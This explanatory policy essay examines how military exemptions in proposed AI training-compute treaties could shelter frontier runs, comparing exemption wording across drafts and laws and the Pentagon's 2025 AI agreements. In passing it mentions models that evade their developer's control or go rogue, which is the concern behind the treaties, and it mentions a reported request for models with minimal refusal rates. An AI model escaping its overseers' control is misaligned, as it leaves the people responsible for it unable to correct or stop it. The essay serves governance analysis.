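# How defense contracts could shelter frontier AI training runs from treaty limits

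## Training limits, base models and military exemptions

A training limit is a treaty rule that bans training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation, or requires a licence for it. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such treaties since 2023, mostly out of fear that more capable systems could escape human control or help people build weapons, but none is in force. A military exemption excludes military, defense or national security activity from a treaty's limits. If a treaty contained both, a developer with a large civilian project would have a reason to call it defense work. Doing so is relabelling, and it is retroactive reclassification if the computation has already started.

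### From base model to product

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the run adjusts step by step until the model performs well on its training data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It applies the term to any process that optimizes the parameters, from the first pass over the data to the last round of tuning.

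Developers first pre-train a model on a large and varied body of data, which produces a base model with general knowledge that is not yet adapted to any customer. In post-training, they adapt it by training it on worked examples of a task, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or teaching it to use software tools. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pre-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. That estimate dates from 2023, and developers have put more computation into post-training since, so the share is probably higher now.

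One base model can support both a consumer chatbot and a tool on a military network because pretraining, which uses most of the computation, teaches general subjects such as grammar, programming, chemistry and geography. A company could post-train one copy of the model to answer shoppers' questions and another to summarise intelligence reports, and the two products would still share nearly all of their computation. The four companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025 all sell general-purpose models to the public as well. A training run is mixed-purpose if the developer intends the model for both civilian and military users, or supplies it to both. There is no meaningful way to calculate what fraction of such a run was military, because most of the computation served both groups.

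### Why the limits count operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, and a training limit caps the total for a run. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rate to the car's speed.

Most people who draft these limits care about what a model can do and use computation as a stand-in. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, so a capability limit would often take effect only once the dangerous model existed. A developer does know the approximate amount of computation before starting, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Pistillo and colleagues add that nobody can train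 a model without computation, that outsiders can verify the amount afterwards, and that computation is expensive enough that a high threshold does not burden universities and small firms. Scher and colleagues draw a parallel with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit like this prevents disputes over what a vaguer term means.

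Training computation is only a rough stand-in for risk. The link between more computation and better performance rests on observed trends, known as scaling laws, and some researchers covered in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) doubt that such trends can support a measure of risk. Post-training makes the measure less reliable still. Pistillo and colleagues cite gains from it equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit also allows more capable models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about a ninth as much computation in two years.

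For a military exemption, the most important property of a compute limit is that it counts operations regardless of their purpose. Drafters usually consider this a strength, since an inspector can enforce the limit without asking whether the customer is a bank or an air force. With an exemption, the inspector has to ask, and the answer depends on contracts, plans and intentions, which chips don't record.

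### The thresholds on offer

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the four proposals that name a strict limit: the draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a global "pause button" built on control of chips and data centers; *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023); and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

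| Proposal | Forbids training above | Requires a licence, registration or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The figures for Scher and colleagues and for Aguirre match their own texts, while those for Al Ramiah and colleagues and for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Aguirre offers his figure as an example of how a limit might work, starting with a request from the US executive to companies rather than with a treaty. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the frontier of August 2025 (they put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3×10^24 FLOP) to leave a margin for better algorithms. In the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, regulation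 starts at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, but crossing such a threshold often brings audits and other duties rather than a ban.

How a treaty counts training computation can matter as much as where it sets the limit. According to Pistillo and colleagues, there is no agreed standard for counting it, and published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Aguirre's stricter method adds the computation spent on fine-tuning, and on preparing the data for it, to the base model's total, so even a light military adaptation of an over-limit base model also exceeds the limit. If a treaty counted each run separately, the same adaptation would fall below the limit, and the developer would need an exemption only for the general-purpose base model.

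### What is in force

So far, rules based on training-compute thresholds have imposed duties on the developers of large runs without banning the runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and the provider then takes on extra obligations. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

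In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' official accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council described the same two things but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training.

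*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He did not mention capping computation, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At that date, the two leading AI powers had a forum and an alert line. How a military exemption would work under a training limit can only be inferred from draft treaties and the record of other agreements.

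### The example run

Suppose a treaty forbids civilian runs above 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the table, and a developer plans a run of 3×10^27. The developer has one million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 AI chip, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they deliver 40% of that speed.

- Working speed: 1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^20 FLOP per second
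- Duration: 3×10^27 ÷ 4×10^20 = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days
- Chip-hours: 1,000,000 × 7.5 million ÷ 3,600 = about 2.1 billion
- Cost at $2 per chip-hour: about $4.2 billion

The chip speed is rounded up from the 989 trillion FLOP per second that Scher and colleagues give for an H100, and the exact figure would add one day to the run. The 40% rate is an assumption. At 50%, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates for a newer chip, the run would take 69 days and cost about $3.3 billion.

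The hourly price is also an assumption, but the chips' purchase price gives a rough check on it. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. Over four years of constant use, that is roughly 90 cents an hour per chip, excluding electricity, buildings, networking and staff. A rental price of $2 an hour is therefore plausible. At $3, the bill would be about $6.3 billion.

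The run crosses the limit late on its 29th day, with 58 days still to go. A developer could therefore start without an exemption and have four weeks to find one before the run broke the limit, unless the treaty required the developer to declare the run's planned total compute at the start. Under the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the same chips would cross in 42 minutes.

The run is also very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so a million would draw about a gigawatt. They judge that satellites reliably spot data centers above 10 megawatts when nobody is trying to hide them. Even if the developer split the chips among ten sites, each would draw about 100 megawatts, ten times that threshold. Rivals would probably know that something large was running, so the dispute would be about its purpose.

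### Breach, withdrawal and circumvention

If the developer's government wants the run to go ahead, it could let the run pass 10^27 FLOP without an exemption, but this open breach of the treaty would do the full damage to its reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that the prospect of such damage is chiefly what would hold the great powers to a treaty whose members cannot switch off one another's chips.

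A state can lawfully escape a treaty's limits by withdrawing. Finke explains that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave on the terms the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties, and that it can plead a fundamental change of circumstances only in narrow conditions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both allowed a party to leave if it disclosed the extraordinary events behind its decision. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, so a government that followed the rules would wait longer to leave than its developer would need to complete the example training run. Withdrawing would also release its rivals from any duty to show restraint towards it.

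A state can avoid both drawbacks through circumvention, which means staying in the treaty and keeping to its letter while defeating its purpose. Developers could circumvent the threshold by building several models below it and combining their outputs, or by moving the work to a country with looser rules. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals to catch firms that do either. Drafters can prohibit such arrangements with an anti-circumvention clause. Scher and colleagues include one for hardware, which bars states from splitting up or reassigning chips so that a cluster no longer meets the definition that triggers monitoring.

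Relabelling uses the exemption instead. The developer does not have to shrink, divide or move the run, the government gives no notice, and the other parties remain bound. Whether relabelling circumvents the treaty or breaches it depends on how the exemption is worded. If the exemption covers any run that a defense ministry helps to pay for, a small contract could make the example run technically compliant. If it covers only runs that serve exclusively military users, declaring the example run to be defense work would be false, and other states would have to prove that without seeing inside the program.

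## How the wording of an exemption decides what it shelters

Drafters can define a "military" training run by how the model is used, the purpose of the run, the source of its funding, or its operator or site. The choice matters because the same run can count as military under a rule about who pays for it but not under a rule about who uses the model, or the reverse. The rules below are illustrations, worded as loosely as a government might want if it were trying to protect its own programs.

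| Test | The limit does not apply to a training run... |
|---|---|
| Use | whose model armed forces or intelligence services use |
| Purpose | that a developer carries out for national defense |
| Money | that a defense ministry funds in whole or in part |
| Operator or site | that armed forces carry out, or that takes place at a site under their control |

### Four tests and one run

To apply these rules to the example run, suppose the developer plans to sell the model to the public and has also promised a copy to its country's defense ministry. The ministry pays $100 million of the $4.2 billion cost, and the developer trains the model in its own data centers.

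The use test exempts the run because the ministry will use the model. It would exempt almost any general-purpose run whose developer has a military customer, even if the developer never sought that customer. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama among American command systems. The US company Scale AI made it by adapting Llama, which Meta had trained for general use and released openly. Under the sample rule, Scale AI's work would retroactively make Meta's run military.

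The use test also can't be applied in time to enforce a limit. The example run crosses the limit on its 29th day, when the model has no users yet, so an inspector who arrives then can check only the plans for who will use it.

A drafter could narrow the test to models that help in combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer a criterion that would work, although they want extra oversight of AI weapons and are not proposing an exemption. It covers systems that need AI methods to function and that use those methods, with some autonomy, to contribute to targeting or to advice on lethal force. A chatbot that drafts a ministry's letters would not qualify. But a targeting system can contain a general-purpose model, and one such system would be enough to exempt the base model's entire training run.

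The purpose test can be applied earlier, since a developer can state its purpose before the run begins. The evidence would be documents such as a program plan, board minutes, or a statement of work. In the example, the developer could truthfully write that the run supports national defense, because it will produce a model the ministry wants, or that it will produce a better shopping assistant. Pre-training advances both aims, so the sample rule exempts any run for which a developer can describe a plausible defense benefit. That probably includes every frontier run, because a model good at writing software is useful to a cyber command. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that oversight of military AI has to start from how systems behave, "not how they are labeled", and a purpose test depends heavily on labels.

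The third sample rule is easier to audit because payments leave invoices. The ministry's $100 million is about 2.4% of the cost of the run, but even one dollar would be enough under "in whole or in part". The rule therefore exempts any general-purpose run that a ministry has helped pay for. If "funds" includes subscriptions that the ministry buys once the model is on sale, the rule exempts the runs of all the ministry's AI suppliers.

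Requiring the ministry to pay more than half the cost would help, although the parties could then argue over whether that means the cost of renting the chips or of buying them. At the price used earlier, about $31,000 each, the developer's million chips cost about $31 billion. A payment of $2.1 billion covers half the cost of renting them for the run but about 7% of the cost of buying them. A test based on funding can also deny an exemption to a run that few people would call civilian, such as when a company pays to train a targeting model itself, hoping to sell it to the ministry later.

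The example run fails only the operator test, because a company is training the model on its own premises. Inspectors can check much of this from outside by finding out who owns the site, who guards it and who employs the engineers. The weak point is the word "control", because the ministry could lease the data centers and post sentries at the gates while the same engineers ran the same code on the same chips. The run would then qualify, and the sample rule would not stop the company from selling the model afterwards. The test allows any general-purpose run that the parties can house on a military site, and it forbids a purely military run in a commercial data center.

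A single word can change whether the example run is exempt. If the use, purpose and money rules each contained the word "exclusively", the run would fail all three. The same word would narrow an operator rule less, since a ministry could train a general-purpose model entirely by itself and then hand it to industry. The conjunction between the tests also matters. A treaty that joins them with "or" exempts the example run, which meets three of them, but a treaty that requires both military money and a military operator does not.

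### "Exclusively" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its military exemption on both use and purpose. Article 2(3) exempts an AI system to the extent that it is supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption does not depend on the type of organization or the source of funding, so a private contractor qualifies on the same terms as an army.

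An earlier draft of this wording was narrower. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society organization, asked whether under that draft an armed force has a "military purpose" when it identifies people remotely by their faces or other features on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission (ECNL, 2022). It also asked about a civilian body that uses the same system in an EU security operation. The final text makes the civilian case easier, because the exemption now depends only on the purpose and not on the body's status, but the peacekeeping case is still hard.

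The draft exclusion covered systems *developed* or used exclusively for military purposes. The final version drops development and applies to supply and use, both of which come after training. A treaty negotiator who copied Article 2(3) into a training limit would therefore have to define what makes a training run, rather than a product, exclusively military.

Recital 24 covers systems with both military and civilian uses. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves. Under Recital 24, a provider that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. Armed forces that buy the system can still use it for military work without the Act applying to that use. If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or policing work, even temporarily, the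 system comes within the Act, and that user must bring it into compliance unless it already complies.

Under these rules, the example developer gets no exemption for a product it sells to both the public and the ministry. The ministry's own military use would be exempt, but the developer would still have its duties as the supplier. Anyone worried about relabelling should welcome this result, which comes mainly from the word "exclusively".

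The rule on later civilian use would not work as well in a treaty. It works in the AI Act because a company can perform most of the Act's duties late, by writing the missing documentation or testing the system before civilians use it. But a developer cannot comply with a training cap after the run is over. If the developer declared the example run exclusively military, trained for 87 days and then opened the model to the public, it would already have performed the 3×10^27 operations. A treaty that copied recital 24 would need to attach some other consequence to later civilian use.

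It is also doubtful that the exclusion covers general-purpose models. The Act treats models and systems separately. Its definition of a general-purpose model includes the condition that it "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Article 2(3) excludes only AI *systems*. The legislators knew how to write a broader exclusion, because the one for scientific research in Article 2(6) names both systems and models.

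Comparing the two paragraphs suggests that a company that markets a general-purpose model keeps its duties as a model provider even if a customer builds an exclusively military system on it. A practical reason to want this outcome is that exempting the model because of one application would also exempt the capabilities in all the others. As Schwab and colleagues point out, training establishes a model's capabilities, and every system built on the model inherits them.

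A government could answer with the opening words of Article 2(3), which preserve the member states' own powers over national security, whatever body they entrust with the work. If a member state commissioned a model for its intelligence service alone, it could claim that the whole project fell under those powers. It could also argue that nobody had placed the model on the market, the step that triggers a model provider's duties. That argument has some force for a model that never leaves the service, but very little for the example run, whose developer intends to sell the model to the public.

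### National defense in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024. The convention has two relevant exemptions. Article 3(4) exempts matters relating to national defense, without conditions and without requiring that defense be the only aim. Article 3(2) lets a party exempt activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions.

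For a mixed-purpose run, the defense exemption is much wider than the EU's. It covers any subject matter that relates to defense, which plainly includes a base model that a developer has promised to a defense ministry. Because the clause doesn't include the word "exclusively", the model still qualifies if it is also used for something like shopping. The same clause in a training treaty would probably exempt the example run, as well as the run of any other developer with a defense ministry among its customers.

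The convention's explanatory report narrows the national security exemption by keeping dual-use systems within the convention "in so far as" people intend to use them for purposes other than national security. This is workable for a face-recognition system that both the police and an intelligence service use, because the convention can apply to the police use alone. A training run can't be divided this way, because most of its computation serves every customer at once. Article 3(2) also leaves open how far others may question a party's view of its own security interests, a problem that has also arisen in disputes over the World Trade Organization's security exception.

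This problem has had little occasion to arise under the convention, because Article 3(3) largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would therefore fall outside the convention before anyone had to classify them as military.

Both European exemptions have institutional origins. Recital 24 of the AI Act cites the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and describes public international law as the better framework for regulating lethal force. The convention's explanatory report traces the defense exemption to the Council of Europe's Statute of 1949, which excludes national defense from the organization's remit. None of these reasons implies that military AI is safer than civilian AI. A new treaty between governments that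 command their own armed forces would have no such limit, so its drafters would need a different justification for borrowing the language.

Diplomats may borrow the convention's exemption anyway, because it is familiar. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, five of them Latin American, took part in negotiating the convention. Diplomats who need an exemption quickly often start from one their governments have already accepted.

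### Federal activity and federal contracts in California

California's SB 53 takes a different approach, since a state legislature has limited power over the federal government. The act became law on 29 September 2025, according to the entry *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. The act defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the example run uses 30 times as many.

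The exemption for federal activity is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk". Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that the term covers dangers such as expert-level help with biological weapons, or a model that evades its developer's control, but not risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A California Assembly committee analysis lists this among the exemptions that legislators added by amendment, along with those for information that is already public and for losses in share value.

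This is a form of operator test, with the added condition that the activity be lawful. It exempts very little, because it removes only one source of risk from those a developer has to consider. The model is still a frontier model, and the developer must still provide a framework and a report. In the example, the developer might leave a lawful federal cyber operation out of its risk assessment, but it could not leave out the chance that the model escapes its control in a consumer product. A treaty could likewise exempt a government's own conduct without changing the status of the training run that produced the model.

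*SB 53* forbids frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from disclosing certain information to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. A secrecy clause in a defense contract could conflict with that rule. Legislators could resolve such conflicts by writing an exemption into a statute for cases where it conflicts with a federal contract. The scope of the exemption then depends on how much of the statute stops applying.

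If an exemption waives only the duty that conflicts with a federal contract, the developer must still meet all the others. If it waives the whole statute for any model under a federal contract, the officials and company lawyers who write the contract decide how far the law reaches. Even the narrow version could be a problem in a treaty that caps training. It would shelter the example run only if the contract *required* the developer to train above the limit, but the ministry wants the model and can write that requirement into the contract.

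### Where the treaty proposals stand

One international proposal explicitly excludes military work. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation meets shared standards. Countries could then refuse to import goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries specialized chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack summarize the proposal in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. In a footnote, they exclude systems "built by states for military or intelligence purposes" because they expect such systems "to require a distinct regulatory approach".

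That is a reason for handling military AI somewhere else, but the footnote does not describe where. Its wording is still fairly tight, because it combines an operator test (a state must build the system) with a purpose test (the system must be for military or intelligence work). The example run fails the operator test because a company is building the model. It is unclear whether a company working under a state's direct authority would pass. If "built by states" includes that arrangement, a contract that puts the run under a ministry's direction could satisfy the operator test, and the purpose test is easy to meet. The trade sanctions would not necessarily apply either. Civilian products that used the model would come from a certified country, so that country's trading partners would have no automatic ground to refuse them.

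Drafters who fear losing control of AI have instead covered military systems explicitly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit "the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the cap. A later paragraph of the same article bans human-level AI "for civilian or military purposes", regardless of how much computation went into it. Under that language, the example run is unlawful whether it is labeled civilian or military.

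Miotti gives no separate argument for covering armed forces, but the preamble implies one. It attributes the danger both to systems that nobody controls and to people who misuse them, and it mentions races between countries as well as between corporations. An army can lose control of a model as easily as a company can. The draft also requires states to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, with no exception for military sites. It does distinguish civilian from military work in one place, where it requires *civilian* developers to share evidence of danger and puts no matching duty directly on military laboratories. The treaty accommodates national security through its withdrawal clause, which lets a government leave on six months' notice if it feels its supreme interests are at stake.

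Miotti also co-wrote *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a different kind of exemption. It would ban advanced AI development everywhere except at a single international institution. This is a pure operator test, and no national body can be the operator, so a defense contract would not help a developer get around the ban. The consortium could lawfully train the example model, but neither the developer nor its country's army could.

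Scher and colleagues give the fullest reason for covering everybody. Their main fear is a superintelligent system that its makers cannot control, which would be as dangerous in a military facility as in a company's. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They argue that each side therefore needs assurance that the other has no secret program, and they call for coordination that includes "all relevant companies and governments". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) shorter *Summary* (2026) bases the case on shared interest, since nobody gains from building superhuman machines that then go rogue.

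*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts such a view into a treaty article. It uses the same training thresholds as Scher and colleagues. Each party promises not to conduct training runs above the limit and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The first promise covers the party's own armed forces, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by having them conduct the run.

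The draft does allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An executive council can authorize them by a two-thirds vote if the agency's director judges them safe, and runs above the limit then proceed under the agency's oversight. The list is open-ended, so a state could ask for a military exception under "other activities", but it would need two-thirds of the council to agree. If the council began with only the United States and China as members, as Scher and colleagues suggest, both would have to agree.

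These drafts differ from the one by Trager and colleagues because they have a different purpose. Certification is meant to address a wide range of harms, starting with algorithmic bias, and armed forces may reasonably need their own rules for many of those. A treaty against uncontrollable AI has no comparable reason to exempt them, because the danger it addresses comes from the model itself.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, along with an agreement that denies advanced chips to countries outside the new agency's safeguards. He quotes the IAEA's Statute, which obliges the IAEA to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". When he adapts this sentence for AI, he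 drops the military condition and has his agency ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in "an unsafe or insecure manner". Under that wording, whether a training run was acceptable would depend on its safety, not on whether it was military or civilian.

The omission fits the rest of his plan. Belfield regards frontier AI as far more dual-use than particle physics and proposes that the United States and its allies build it together with private companies. He models the project partly on the F-35 fighter program, and cites the internet and GPS as American defense projects that spread into civilian life. Licensed companies and public agencies would adapt the finished AI model for their own users. Such a project would have military origins, some military funding, and many civilian uses, so the four tests would give conflicting results from the start.

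His paper offers no clause to settle the disagreement. Under general international law, a treaty binds the whole state, including its armed forces, unless the parties agree otherwise, so an agreement that did not mention the military would still cover it. A defense ministry that learned this after its government had signed would have a strong reason to claim that the government never intended to include the military.

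## What the Pentagon's 2025 agreements cover

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each to develop AI prototypes. Under a treaty with a military exemption, a developer would probably show inspectors agreements like these first, because each names a military customer. Whether they would support a claim that a base model is exempt depends on what the Pentagon was buying. The public evidence consists of official notices, a database entry, company statements and heavily redacted contract documents.

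### The awards and the money

OpenAI was the first company to sign. In a June 2025 contract notice, the Department of War (the Trump administration's later name for the Department of Defense) announced a $200 million award to OpenAI's public-sector subsidiary to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and "enterprise" (office) use. The department expected the work to finish in July 2026, with most of it done around Washington. It committed $1,999,998 at signing, from its research, development, testing and evaluation budget.

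On 14 July the Department of War published almost identical notices for Google's public-sector subsidiary and for a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. The department's first commitment to Google was again $1,999,998. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces the AIQ Phase notice, which gives the same sum but does not name the company's owner. The matching date, sum and wording suggest that AIQ Phase signed on behalf of Anthropic or xAI.

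The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made all four awards. In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) said the awards would help the department develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The office described a "commercial-first approach", and its head, Doug Matty, spoke of using "commercially available solutions". The announcement mentions computing resources only once, in a sentence about a separate partnership to pool the federal government's buying power.

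OpenAI described more modest work than the word "warfighting" suggests. DefenseScoop reported that the company expected to help the Pentagon prototype ways to improve military families' access to health care, simplify the handling of purchasing data, and support cyber defense. Anthropic described a two-year agreement and mentioned Claude Gov, its line of models for government customers.

The $200 million in each agreement is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon may pay. The amount it had actually committed to OpenAI, called the obligated amount, had barely changed nine months later. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, listed about $2.0 million on 31 March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the award's recorded potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the announced ceiling. The true total could be higher,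 because public records can lag behind spending and may omit classified work.

### What counts as a prototype

The Pentagon made each award through an other transaction agreement. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a flexible, legally binding instrument for funding research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern traditional contracts. The Pentagon uses it to attract companies that would avoid ordinary defense procurement.

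The law behind these agreements, section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, uses the word "prototype" much more broadly than everyday English does. A prototype project can be a proof of concept, a pilot, or a novel application of commercial technology for defense purposes. A company could therefore deliver one without training anything, by connecting one of its existing commercial models to a military database and showing that an analyst can use the result.

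The same section allows the Pentagon to follow a successful prototype with a production contract, without a new competition, if it held a competition for the original award. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded, so a successful prototype could lead directly from the initial $2 million to a much larger purchase, though that purchase could still be for access to existing models.

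The official notices also describe the awards as "fixed amount", meaning the government pays an agreed sum for agreed results instead of reimbursing the company's costs. HigherGov adds that OpenAI's agreement is exempt from the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how contractors divide their costs among contracts. This is a problem for an inspector applying a money test, because the payment records would probably show which deliverables the Pentagon accepted and what it paid for them, but would not need to show whether the company spent the money on engineers, chips or anything else.

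### What the released papers contain

Much more detail came out in September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It dates all four deals to July 2025, although the official notice dates OpenAI's to June.

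The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The intended applications range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". A government lawyer could quote this language to support a treaty exemption. But the stated purpose applies to the prototypes, and a prototype may be a thin layer of software on top of a model that the company trained for general use.

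More broadly, all four agreements express the Pentagon's hope that its exchanges with the companies would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" to deal with problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. "Frontier AI models" could mean the base models themselves. A developer who wanted to relabel a training run as defense work would argue that the Pentagon had contracted to improve the model and that each new base model was another round of improvement.

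The phrase more naturally has a narrower meaning. In The Intercept's account, it describes a benefit the Pentagon expected from working closely with the companies, and "refinement" usually means adjusting something that already exists. Post-training on military tasks would fit that meaning, as would reporting faults that the company then fixes. Neither the phrase nor its published context mentions a pre-training run, an amount of computation or a data center.

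The terms on information sharing are stronger evidence of military influence on training. The companies could receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". In return, they would brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI, and staff from all four companies would join the Pentagon in simulated crises. A company that received such briefings might well change what it trained next. That would make the Pentagon an influential customer, like a hospital chain whose complaints might shape the next model's medical knowledge.

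Later versions of the agreements list additional deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Those descriptions are where one would look for evidence that the Pentagon had started paying for training.

### The disputed text on refusals

One of the released documents, an amended version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, appears to go beyond software built on commercial models. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, its deliverables include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the agreement defines as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request, usually for safety reasons.

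OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document looked like an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. It had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release bore a draft marking. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026 to accept an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. (The Intercept is also suing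 OpenAI over copyright, in a separate case.)

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, and this suggests that the department asked for a model with few refusals. Whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording will remain unclear until the government releases the correct document.

The heading about refining "Mission Models" matters more for a training limit than the disputed sentence below it. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading, although the government blacked out everything beneath it. The Pentagon therefore seems to have been buying work on model variants by early 2026. A developer can reduce a model's refusals by post-training it or loosening the filters around it, and neither requires a new base model.

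### From prototypes to classified networks

The amendments of early 2026 resulted from a change in Pentagon policy. In 2025 the companies could still restrict how the military used their models. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use had to comply with the company's policies, which prohibited developing or using weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*). Anthropic's agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's (2026) letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

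According to Warren's letter, Hegseth published a memo on 9 January 2026 under which the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that offered their models for "any lawful use", so companies with existing contracts had to renegotiate. On 23 February xAI accepted such terms for classified systems, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. OpenAI reached its own deal four days later.

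OpenAI published some of the agreement's wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to clauses on autonomous weapons and surveillance. OpenAI said it would supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software around them, and give the Pentagon no "guardrails off" versions. The Intercept found that, under the amendment of 27 February, OpenAI engineers would work inside the military to help staff use the system, and could go to combatant commands. A section headed "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out.

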